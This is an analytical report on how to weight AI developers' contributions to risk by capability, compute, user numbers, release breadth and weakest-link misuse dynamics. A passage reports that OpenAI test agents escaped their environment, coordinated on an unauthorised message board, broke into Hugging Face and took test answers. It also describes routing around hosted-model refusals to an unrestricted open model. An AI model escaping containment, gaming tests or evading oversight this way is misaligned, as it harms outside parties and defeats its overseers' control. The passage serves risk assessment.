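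A general score can also understate a dangerous ability, because, as Epoch AI notes, a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An estimate of cyberattack risk should therefore use a cyber index, and for Anthropic it should use Mythos Preview rather than the Opus model in the table.

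### Three possible weights

Distance from the best model is the easiest weight to calculate. Gaps between scores don't depend on where the scale starts, and Epoch AI found that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A weight could therefore halve for every 5 points a company trails the leader:

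weight = 2^(−gap / 5)

Anthropic's gap of 3.2 points gives a weight of 0.64, and Z.ai's gap of 9.4 gives 0.27. The formula assumes that doubling the length of tasks doubles the potential harm, which nobody has shown. The weights also depend only on relative position, so they would stay the same if every company gained 20 points, even though all the models would be more dangerous.

Counting thresholds crossed avoids both problems. Each harm has its own calculation, in which a company gets a weight of 1 if its models can cause the harm and 0 if they cannot. This requires independent tests such as AISI's, which are noisy. A model that could finish an attack 10% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and an evaluator would then wrongly give its developer a weight of 0. This method also gives a company just below the threshold the same weight as one that is years away.

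An analyst could instead weight a company by the estimated share of the coming year in which its models will be above the threshold. One way to estimate this is to assume that trailing companies keep pace with the frontier, which Epoch AI estimates has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Z.ai would then reach the May 2026 top score in about eight months, for a weight of about 0.33. AISI's direct tests of cyber ability suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, which would make the weight between 0.42 and 0.67.

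The table applies all three weights to cyberattacks, with AISI's simulated 32-step attack as the threshold.

| Weight | OpenAI | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best model, May 2026 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Model has finished the simulated attack | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the year from April 2026 above the threshold | 1 | 1 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

Z.ai scores 0 in the second row because its GLM-5.2 model stalled after about step 11 when AISI tested it in the summer. The third row assumes that the delay AISI measured on earlier capabilities will also apply to this one.

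The choice of weight can change which developer contributes more risk. Suppose Z.ai, with a safety score of 0.88, and OpenAI, with 2.28, have equal exposure. If the leak rate falls linearly as the safety score rises, Z.ai contributes about half as much risk as OpenAI under the distance weight and between 0.7 and 1.1 times as much under the year-ahead weight. If each grade point instead cuts the leak rate tenfold, Z.ai contributes about 7 times as much under the distance weight and 10 to 17 times as much under the year-ahead weight. Under the threshold weight, Z.ai contributes nothing in either case.

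Of the three weights, the threshold weight best describes current risk, provided that someone has run the tests. The distance weight is a fallback for companies or harms that nobody has tested. The year-ahead weight suits decisions that take months to work, such as hiring inspectors or strengthening networks.

### What compute share stands for

Compute share is a developer's fraction of the computing power used for AI. It is a better indicator of what a company could do next than of what its current models can do.

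One reason to include it is that more computing power lets a company train a larger model. A developer knows how much it plans to use before the model exists, which is partly why some laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Computing power also limits how many agents a company can run on its own work, such as research or software development. The relationship is roughly

agent-hours = computing power given to agents × hours / computing power each agent needs

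Agent-hours measure exposure to harms caused by agents inside the company. A company with more chips may also improve its models faster, because research requires experiments that run on chips.

The number of chips a company gives to agents is only a rough guide to how many agents it can run. If two companies use the same number of chips but one's model needs a quarter of the computing power per agent, that company can run four times as many. Training compute is no better a guide to capability, as Epoch AI's estimates for several models show.

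| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute, although Epoch marks both compute figures as speculative. Epoch also thinks GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, slightly outscored Grok 4 with just over a hundredth of its compute. This is partly because later developers can use methods that others have already worked out. A rater who weighted these companies by training compute would put xAI far ahead of OpenAI and treat Moonshot as negligible.

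A company with many users needs many chips to answer them, so its share of total compute rises with its number of users. Multiplying compute share by number of users would therefore count the same scale twice. Multiplying it by current capability is also partly double counting, since past compute helped to produce that capability. Compute share makes more sense as an input to a forecast of future capability, or as an upper bound on internal agent-hours.

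Outsiders would struggle to measure a developer's compute share. Epoch AI's data includes no training compute for some of the models that matter most, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shares also go out of date quickly. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If the rest of the industry grew at that rate while a company with a 20% share added no compute, its share would fall to about 11% in seven months.

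### When a laggard's low weight expires

Weighting by current capability gives a low weight to a developer that trails the frontier. The obvious objection is that this weight will soon be outdated, because the developer will reach today's dangerous capabilities and may be no more careful when it does.

Several estimates put the best open-weight models well under a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI tested through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months before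 GLM-5.2.

Estimates of how far a developer trails the frontier depend on the test. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months earlier. On the simulated attack, it got only as far as a model nearly 7 months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a 7-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier when it was new. Points on Epoch's index don't convert directly into time either. The average gap of 8 points would take about 7 months to close at 14 points a year, but Epoch measures the delay as 4 months. The frontier moves in jumps, so a company can be close behind in time and still be well behind in score.

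The choice of models can also bias the estimates. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to reach a given benchmark score has often been a little lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky score, which makes open models look further behind than they are.

All these estimates concern the best open-weight or Chinese models. A smaller developer such as Mistral could be much further behind and may not keep pace. Even among the leaders, the delay varies. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7.

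In an invented example, a careful frontier developer has 50 million users and models that can already help people break into company networks. It lets through 2 serious break-ins a year per million users, or 100 a year. A careless developer has 10 million users, but its models won't have this ability for another six months. Until then it contributes nothing to this harm, and afterward it lets through 20 serious break-ins a year per million users.

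A rater who looked only at thresholds crossed today would give the careless developer a weight of zero. But after six months it contributes 200 break-ins a year, twice as many as the careful developer. The two developers' totals are equal after one year, at 100 each, and after two years the careless developer is ahead by 300 to 200. In general, the totals become equal after

time to equal totals = delay × k / (k − 1)

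where k is the number of times more harm the laggard contributes per month once it is above the threshold. In the example k is 2, so a six-month delay gives 12 months. If k were 10, the totals would match after less than seven months. If k is 1 or less, the laggard never catches up, which is likely when it has few users or when the frontier developer is also careless.

A forward-looking weight, such as the year-ahead weight, addresses this objection. In the example, the careful developer contributes 100 break-ins over that year, and the careless developer's contribution depends on its delay.

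| Careless developer's delay | Weight | Break-ins over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.67 | 133 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 100 |
| 7 months | 0.42 | 83 |
| 14 months | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of the two developers reverses within the range of delays that AISI measured. A rater using this weight should therefore publish results for several delays and say when the ranking depends on which delay is correct.

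A reader mostly needs a weight that holds until the next edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, which has come out roughly every six months. A developer six months behind would correctly get a low weight now and a higher one in the next edition. Forecasting further ahead makes the most sense for developers that release open-weight models, since they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

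Forecasts of thresholds are also unreliable. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any given threshold. It also warns that the shrinking lag of open models up to early 2026 doesn't predict whether they will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those jumps are hard to reproduce, a weight that projects future capability from past lags will overstate the risk from developers behind the frontier.

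By the time the careless developer's model can help with ordinary break-ins, the careful frontier developer may have one that makes a worse harm possible. If that harm is five times as severe and the careful developer is no better at preventing it than at preventing break-ins, its contribution rises from 100 to 500 break-in equivalents a year. A fair forecast has to account for both companies' progress, which weakens the objection considerably.

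Delay may also reduce the harm that a capability does when it spreads. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. If defenders fixed half of the weaknesses that the careless developer's model would exploit, its contribution would drop from 200 to 100 a year, and its total would never catch up.

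Preparation helps more against some attacks than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Epoch places 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber ability, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. In cases like this, an attacker can locate the weakness from the fix, and a model well behind the frontier is already capable enough to exploit it.

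## Deployment scale: users, release breadth and internal use

A model's capability affects how much harm each unit of use could do. Deployment scale is the number of units, and the right unit depends on how people use the model.

For a chatbot, the natural unit of deployment scale is a person or a conversation, because harms such as encouraging self-harm happen between the model and one user. If a developer lets other organisations run or resell its model, a rater also has to count copies of the model and the apps and cloud services through which people reach it. For agents, the unit is the agent-hour, whether they work for a customer or inside the company that built them. A customer who leaves 50 agents running for eight hours overnight counts as one user but uses 400 agent-hours.

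Adding up the three kinds of exposure gives

risk contributed = users × harm per user + use of copies that others run × harm per use + agent-hours × harm per agent-hour

The terms shouldn't overlap, so a customer's agent-hours belong only in the last one.

### People in distress on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published enough figures to start this calculation for mental health. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the totals are

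800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people a week

A chatbot with 10 million users and the same mix of people would have 15,000 people in the first group and 7,000 in the second. The two groups can't be added together, because some people show both kinds of sign.

These figures count people in difficulty, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them were probably unwell before they opened the app, and some may have got useful help from it. An estimate of harm needs two more factors:

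people harmed = users × share in distress × share who get a bad reply × chance that a bad reply causes harm

OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut bad replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in ordinary use, but it didn't publish how common they were before or after. In its test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would give 108,000 bad replies a week, if each person got one reply that mattered.

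That number could be far off in either direction. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But a person in crisis may send many messages. If 1% of replies are bad, someone who gets 20 replies has about an 18% chance of getting at least one bad one.

The share of users in distress is uncertain too. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and because these cases are rare, even a low error rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true rate is 0.10%, or 800,000 people, and OpenAI's system finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users, it adds about 400,000 people. The total is then 1.2 million, which is 50% too high. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

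Rates also depend on whether they are measured per user or per message. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. If one company reported its rate by user and another by message, the second could look seven times safer even if the two were equally safe.

For harms like these, the number of users in distress is a better measure of exposure than the total number of users. If 1% of a companion app's 80 million users were in suicidal distress, 800,000 people would be at risk. The app would have two-thirds as many people at risk as ChatGPT, with a tenth as many users.

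### Comparing companies by users

The companies in the AI Safety Index report different measures of their user numbers, which complicates weighting them by number of users. The table gives the best available figures for four of the companies.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 800 million | People using ChatGPT each week | October 2025 |
| xAI | About 117 million | People using its chatbot, Grok, each month | March 2026 |
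| Anthropic | More than 11,900 | Customers that brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months | September 2026 |
| Mistral | No figure | | |

The xAI figure of 117 million monthly Grok users comes from SpaceX's share prospectus, as reported by Social Media Today. The weekly number cannot be higher, because a monthly count includes people who use Grok only once or twice a month. Grok also replies to posts on the social network X, which has about 550 million users, so people who never use Grok can see its output or appear in it. A count of Grok users leaves them out.

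Anthropic's figure is the hardest to compare. The company filed its own prospectus in October 2026, and the customer numbers in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* rank customers by revenue, which gives little indication of how many people use Claude. One customer could be a law firm with 200 staff or a software company that has put Claude into a product with millions of users. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so many people may use it without an Anthropic account.

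Such figures also go out of date quickly. The number of Anthropic customers bringing in at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, and the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Many customers pay by the token, so revenue is a rough guide to how much they use the models, though changes in price or in the mix of models would distort it.

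The market research firm EMARKETER forecasts in *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* that 30% of US internet users will use ChatGPT each week in 2026, 21.8% will use Google's Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude. These figures are comparable across the three companies, but they cover only the US and don't measure how much each person uses the service.

These figures are still good enough to test for rank reversals in harms to individual users. A reversal occurs when the exposure ratio between two companies is larger than the leak ratio. The table uses the overall Index scores and the same three conversions from grades to leak rates as before. It assumes the companies' models and users are otherwise alike.

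| Better-graded company and rival | Exposure ratio | Leak ratio, straight line | Leak ratio, each point halves | Leak ratio, each point tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI and xAI | At least 6.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.18 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

OpenAI contributes more risk than Google DeepMind or xAI under the two milder conversions. Under the tenfold conversion, it contributes less than Google DeepMind, and also less than xAI unless Grok has fewer than about 19 million weekly users. Anthropic contributes less than OpenAI under all three conversions because it has a better grade and fewer users.

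The xAI row also assumes that ChatGPT has not lost users since October 2025. The comparison with Google DeepMind is the weakest, because the two companies' scores are only 0.27 points apart and the forecast could easily be wrong by enough to change the result.

Anthropic's favourable position applies only to consumer use. EMARKETER says that 80% of the company's business comes from enterprise clients, many of which use Claude for coding and other long tasks. Anthropic's exposure to harms caused by agents could therefore be larger than OpenAI's even though it has far fewer users, but the figures above are not enough to determine whether it is. User numbers may also matter little for harms that depend on a few determined attackers.

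### How widely a developer releases a model

A developer can keep a model to itself, give access to selected organisations, offer it to the public as a service, or publish the weights. Each step gives more people access, and once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it.

| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Can the developer withdraw it? |
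|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff and the agents they run | Potentially all use | Yes |
| Selected organisations | Customers the developer has approved | Use that passes through its servers | Yes |
| Public service | Almost anyone with an account | Use that passes through its servers, perhaps less through resellers | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, or a host that has it | Only use of its own service | No |

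Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of selected access. Counting organisations greatly understates the exposure if those few approved customers use the model heavily. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities for $50 or less per run. At that price, one organisation with $1 million could pay for at least 20,000 runs. With vetted customers, the risk comes mainly from a dishonest employee, a stolen account or an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

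In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The government could suspend the model only because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If a developer has published a model's weights, the government can order it to stop offering the model but can't remove the copies that others have already downloaded.

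A developer that finds a serious flaw in a service it runs could shut the service down within a week, even one with 100 million users. It can't withdraw an open model, whose users may grow from 100,000 to a million in two years. A rating that looks ahead could therefore count an open model's expected use over its whole life instead of its use this month. Such a forecast would be very uncertain, since people also abandon old models when better ones come out.

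### Why user counts don't limit open-weight exposure

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and datasets. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked work involving malware. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), they then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines without safety restrictions.

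Z.ai would not have counted Hugging Face as a user of its service, and its staff could not have seen what Hugging Face asked the model to do. Hugging Face's use was beneficial, but a criminal seeking help with malware could have used the model the same way, and Z.ai's staff could not have seen those requests either.

The number of people using an open-weight developer's own service is a minimum for the number using its model, because other companies may offer the same model to their customers and individuals may run private copies that nobody else knows about. A rater who multiplied the official user count by a leak rate would get a minimum for total exposure, but would not know whether the true figure was twice as large or a hundred times as large.

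The leak rate is also different away from the developer's service. A company that runs its own chatbot can block dangerous requests, ban accounts and look for patterns across conversations. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusals that the developer trained into it, which users can often remove with further training. A fairer calculation would treat the two groups separately:

risk contributed = users of own service × leak rate with all safeguards + users of outside copies × leak rate with only built-in safeguards

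Suppose a developer has 10 million users on its own service, with 2 serious harms per million users, and another 1 million people use copies of its model elsewhere, with 20 serious harms per million. Each group accounts for 20 harms, so ignoring the outside copies would halve the estimate. The rate could be much higher among people running private copies if they are more likely to have something to hide.

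Downloads are the obvious substitute for user counts. They show interest in a model, and a sharp rise probably means that more people are trying it. But one download can represent very different amounts of use. An automated testing system might download the same model a thousand times and run it for a minute each time, for a total of less than 17 hours of use, while a hosting company might download it once and serve a million customers. People can also share copies without downloading them again from the original site.

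Derivative models, which are modified versions published by other people, show that developers are building on a model. Some have the refusals removed, which is a specific danger. But a count of derivatives doesn't measure exposure. Many are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, and some may have hardly any users. The count would also probably miss a model that a criminal group modified for its own use, since the group has no reason to publish it.

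Download counts can be useful for comparing open models. If one developer's models have 50 times as many downloads as another's on the same platform, they are probably more widely used, even if the true ratio is 10 or 200. The counts are much less useful for comparing Mistral with OpenAI, because there is no known rate for converting downloads into weekly ChatGPT users. A rater could reasonably estimate open-weight exposure as a wide range and report whether a company's rank changes within it.

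### Agents inside the company

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking requests. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and took answers to the test from one of Hugging Face's databases.

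METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The agents were eventually able to run their own code on several of Hugging Face's servers.

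The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI later found that the agents had got into four accounts on other services during the attack, and that its models had accessed a few more in other tests.

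OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so it had no public users. Multiplying users by harm per user would have put its risk at zero, and a law that applied only above a certain number of users would not have covered it.

Agent-hours are a more sensible measure. If 1,200 agents each work for 24 hours, they work 28,800 hours in total, about as many as 14 full-time employees work in a year. A company that runs agents on this scale every day has substantial exposure even if it sells nothing.

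However, the incident doesn't provide a reliable leak rate. The 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) that joined the attack didn't decide independently, because one agent found Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them with the others. For a rater counting breaches, this is closer to one failure than to 700. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that normally apply to customers, so the same models would probably cause less trouble per hour in public use.

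The test shows that grading companies on their practices gives them credit for running more evaluations without counting the added risk to other people against them. OpenAI leads the Index's Risk Assessment domain, a lead the Future of Life Institute attributes to its broad set of evaluations and its use of outside testers. Testing models for dangerous abilities helps a company decide what it can safely release, but it also exposes other people to harm if the agents escape.

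The Index takes some account of internal use. Its company survey includes three questions on the subject, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely inside the company. The questions and the recommendation concern how carefully a company uses its agents. A measure of exposure would also need to include how many hours the agents run, what systems they can reach and which safeguards are on. Only the company has that information, so a rater would have to persuade it to publish the figures or let an auditor check them.

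### Do larger providers leak less?

A large provider sees more misuse than a small one, so it has more chances to learn how to stop it. If a provider's leak rate falls as it grows, a rater who assumes that large and small providers with the same grade have the same leak rate would overestimate the large provider's risk.

This is plausible for rare failures. Suppose that 1% of users showing signs of suicidal planning get a bad reply. At ChatGPT's size that would be 12,000 people a week, enough for OpenAI to study what went wrong and check within days whether a fix worked. A chatbot with 100,000 users and the same mix of people would have one or two cases a week, and its developer might need months to notice a pattern.

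But the leak rate has to fall a long way to cancel out the effect of size. For total harm to stay the same,

required fall in leak rate = 1 − 1 / growth in users

To keep total harm constant, a company must halve its leak rate if its users double and cut it by 90% if they grow tenfold. OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in bad replies about self-harm, which would offset growth of about 2.9 times. It estimated a reduction of about 80% for emotional reliance, where users become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, which would offset fivefold growth. ChatGPT has at least 6.8 times as many weekly users as Grok, so OpenAI's leak rate would have to be at least 85% lower than xAI's for the two to contribute equal harm.

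It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's improvement came from its size. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating replies. A smaller company could hire clinicians too, although it would have fewer real conversations to learn from. OpenAI measured the results itself, against a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

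Scale can also increase the harm a flaw does before anyone fixes it. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, GPT-5 met the company's standard 27% of the time before the update and 92% after it. The test was deliberately hard, so ordinary conversations would have gone better, but GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model, and its weaknesses reached a very large number of people at once.

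The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI for regularly publishing reports on how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems. These reports are good evidence that a large provider can find and stop some of its worst customers, but they can't establish its leak rate because they leave out the cases it missed.

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for helping with fraud. If 1,250 accounts were doing this, it stopped 80% of them, but if 20,000 were, it stopped 5%. A rise in bans is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean better detection or more fraud. A provider could get a better estimate by asking testers to open accounts and imitate fraudsters without telling the staff who look for fraud. If the staff caught 30 out of 50, the provider would have reason to think it was missing about 40% of similar accounts.

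A company may see a problem and still not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI had far more access to its own test systems than it has to its customers' computers. Because this happened during internal testing, it is only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI handles misuse by customers, but it counts against the assumption that more information automatically leads to a lower leak rate.

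A large provider can also lower its own leak rate without preventing the harm. Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model after a hosted one refused them, and an attacker could do the same. The large provider would then contribute less harm, and the developer of the open model would contribute more.

Giving large companies a discount for what they learn from scale also risks double counting, because the Index already gives credit for some of the work that scale makes easier, including internal monitoring and reporting serious incidents. It is safer to set no discount in advance and to lower a company's leak rate only when tests on its own service show that it stops a larger share of harm than its grade implies.

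## Harms that add up and harms set by the weakest developer

Adding up each developer's risk gives the right total only if the harm from each one is separate from the harm from the others. That is a fair assumption when a chatbot harms its own users. It fails when attackers can choose between developers, because one company's refusal doesn't prevent an attack that another company's model will help with.

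Economists have studied the same problem in public goods, which are benefits everyone shares, such as flood protection. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the shared benefit isn't always the sum of what individuals provide. Under his weakest-link rule, it is only as large as the smallest contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security, using the example of a city wall. One builder can make up for another's laziness if the wall's strength depends on the total work, but extra work on the high parts is wasted if it depends on the lowest point.

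The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, drew a similar distinction for AI in October 2025. Some companies' safety policies let them relax safeguards when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that total risk would hardly change. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) replied that whether this is true depends on the type of harm. They discuss accidents, misuse and loss of control separately, and their reasoning implies a different way of calculating total risk for each.

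The two invented developers from the basic argument can illustrate all three. Developer A is large and careful, with 1 billion users, and Developer B is small and careless, with 10 million.

### Accidents

Accidents are harms from a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend, such as giving bad health advice or assisting a suicide attempt. Williams and colleagues expect them to grow with the number of people exposed, so the total is a sum:

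total accidents = users of A × leak rate of A + users of B × leak rate of B

As before, B's leak rate is ten times A's, but A contributes 2,000 serious harms a year and B contributes 200. If A cut its leak rate by 10%, it would prevent 200 harms a year, as many as B would by closing down, assuming B's users didn't move to another chatbot.

If A relaxed its safeguards to B's level, its users would suffer 20,000 serious harms a year, and the total would rise from 2,200 to 20,200. B's poor safeguards would not offset any of this increase, because the two developers have different users.

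Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which come from AI changing the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow as developers deploy more risky models. A plain sum is less convincing for these risks. Schools might cope while a tenth of pupils use chatbots for homework, but have to rethink their teaching once most do. The harm would then depend on total use across all developers, so a developer's million users could matter more or less depending on how many people already used a rival's product.

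### Misuse

An attacker needs only one model, as long as it is capable enough, the attacker can get access to it, and its safeguards are weak enough to get past. If every attacker knows which model is easiest to misuse and can switch to it freely, the total is

successful attacks = attempts × highest success rate among reachable models above the threshold

Suppose that 100 people a year try to use AI to break into company networks, and that both developers' models are capable enough to do it. A's safeguards fail 5% of the time and B's fail 50%, the same tenfold gap as in the accident example. For simplicity, assume that anyone who gets past the safeguards succeeds. All 100 attackers choose B's model, and 50 of them succeed.

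Halving A's failure rate would prevent no attacks, while halving B's would prevent 25. If B became as careful as A, only 5 attackers would succeed, whichever model they chose.

If B's model is below the threshold, the attackers have to use A's model, and 5 of them succeed however careless B is. When B's model crosses the threshold, the number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 50, even if B gains no users.

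Weighting by users would miss this jump. B has about 1% of the users, so a rater would expect one of the 100 attackers to use B's model and the other 99 to use A's. That gives about 5.5 successful attacks, about 0.5 of them from B's model. If attackers switch freely, all 50 successful attacks come from B's model, a hundred times the rater's estimate for B.

A wide gap between safeguards is realistic. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the strength of safeguards against dangerous misuse varies enormously among four leading models.

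Z.ai, which has a much lower safety grade than Anthropic, may be a real case of a smaller developer becoming the weakest point. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had safeguards that were easy to bypass and came close to Mythos Preview on some tests of cyberattack ability. Because GLM-5.3 has open weights and Mythos Preview is restricted, an ordinary criminal would find GLM-5.3 much easier to misuse, even if it is slightly less capable.

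Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account needs independent confirmation. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the frontier on cyber ability doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, because the misuse calculation depends much more on whether a model is above the threshold than on how far it trails the best model.

Misuse risk can also rise simply because more developers cross the threshold. Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join it, because its reliability depends on the least motivated person. If each developer above the threshold has an independent 20% chance of having weak safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three developers and 87% with nine. The average developer is no worse in the second case, but attackers can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards.

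### Will attackers find the easiest model?

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to match those of a rival with an equally capable model, and they doubt all three.

The first is that attackers know the rival's poorly protected model exists and can help them. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker may try a famous model and never hear of the poorly protected one. Relaxing the famous model's safeguards would then help someone who would otherwise have failed.

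Publicity can create awareness quickly. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared images made by Grok, including one of himself in a bikini. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before, and many users asked it to remove the clothing from pictures of women and children.

The second condition is that attackers can easily switch to the rival's model. Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases. But moving from a hosted model to an open one can be harder, since the user may need suitable hardware and the skill to set it up. Hugging Face made this switch while investigating its July break-in, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, but its business is hosting open models, so it probably found the move easier than most criminals would.

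The third condition is no complementarities, meaning that attackers gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which showed that people can do more harm with a combination of models than with any one of them, even when each seems safe by itself.

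When attackers can do more with two models than with one, the careful developer matters more than a calculation based only on the easiest model to misuse implies. If attackers succeed 50 times a year with B's model alone and 60 times when they also use A's, then A's model accounts for the extra 10. Stronger refusals from A's model might not prevent those 10 attacks, because the attackers could be asking it only for help that looks harmless.

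Developers' reports show that attackers move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that appeared to use several models, and links an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted to a group that OpenAI had caught the year before. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that attackers may use different models at different stages. This evidence supports the condition about switching costs and weakens the case for the one about complementarities.

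Other evidence suggests that many attackers don't look for the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, although Anthropic has the best overall grade in the Index. All but one of the cases involved the company's less capable models. The exception was an illicit attempt to train another model on Claude's outputs, known as distillation. Attackers may have avoided the strongest models because of the safeguards on them, but few people had access to those models for most of that period. Anthropic also can't see the attackers who went straight to another company's model, so its cases don't show what proportion of attackers choose Claude.

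In practice, some attackers probably look for the easiest model and the rest use whichever one they already know. In the table, the second group splits between A and B in proportion to how many users each has. The last column shows how many more attacks would succeed if A lowered its safeguards to B's level.

| Attackers who look for the easiest model | Successful attacks out of 100 | Share through B | Extra attacks if A matches B's safeguards |
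|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 9% | 45 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 55% | 40 |
| 50% | 27.7 | 91% | 22 |
| All | 50 | 100% | 0 |

B, the small developer, becomes the larger source of attacks even if only one attacker in ten looks for the easiest model. But the safeguards of A, the large developer, are still worth having unless every attacker does this. If half of them do, relaxing those safeguards would add 22 successful attacks.

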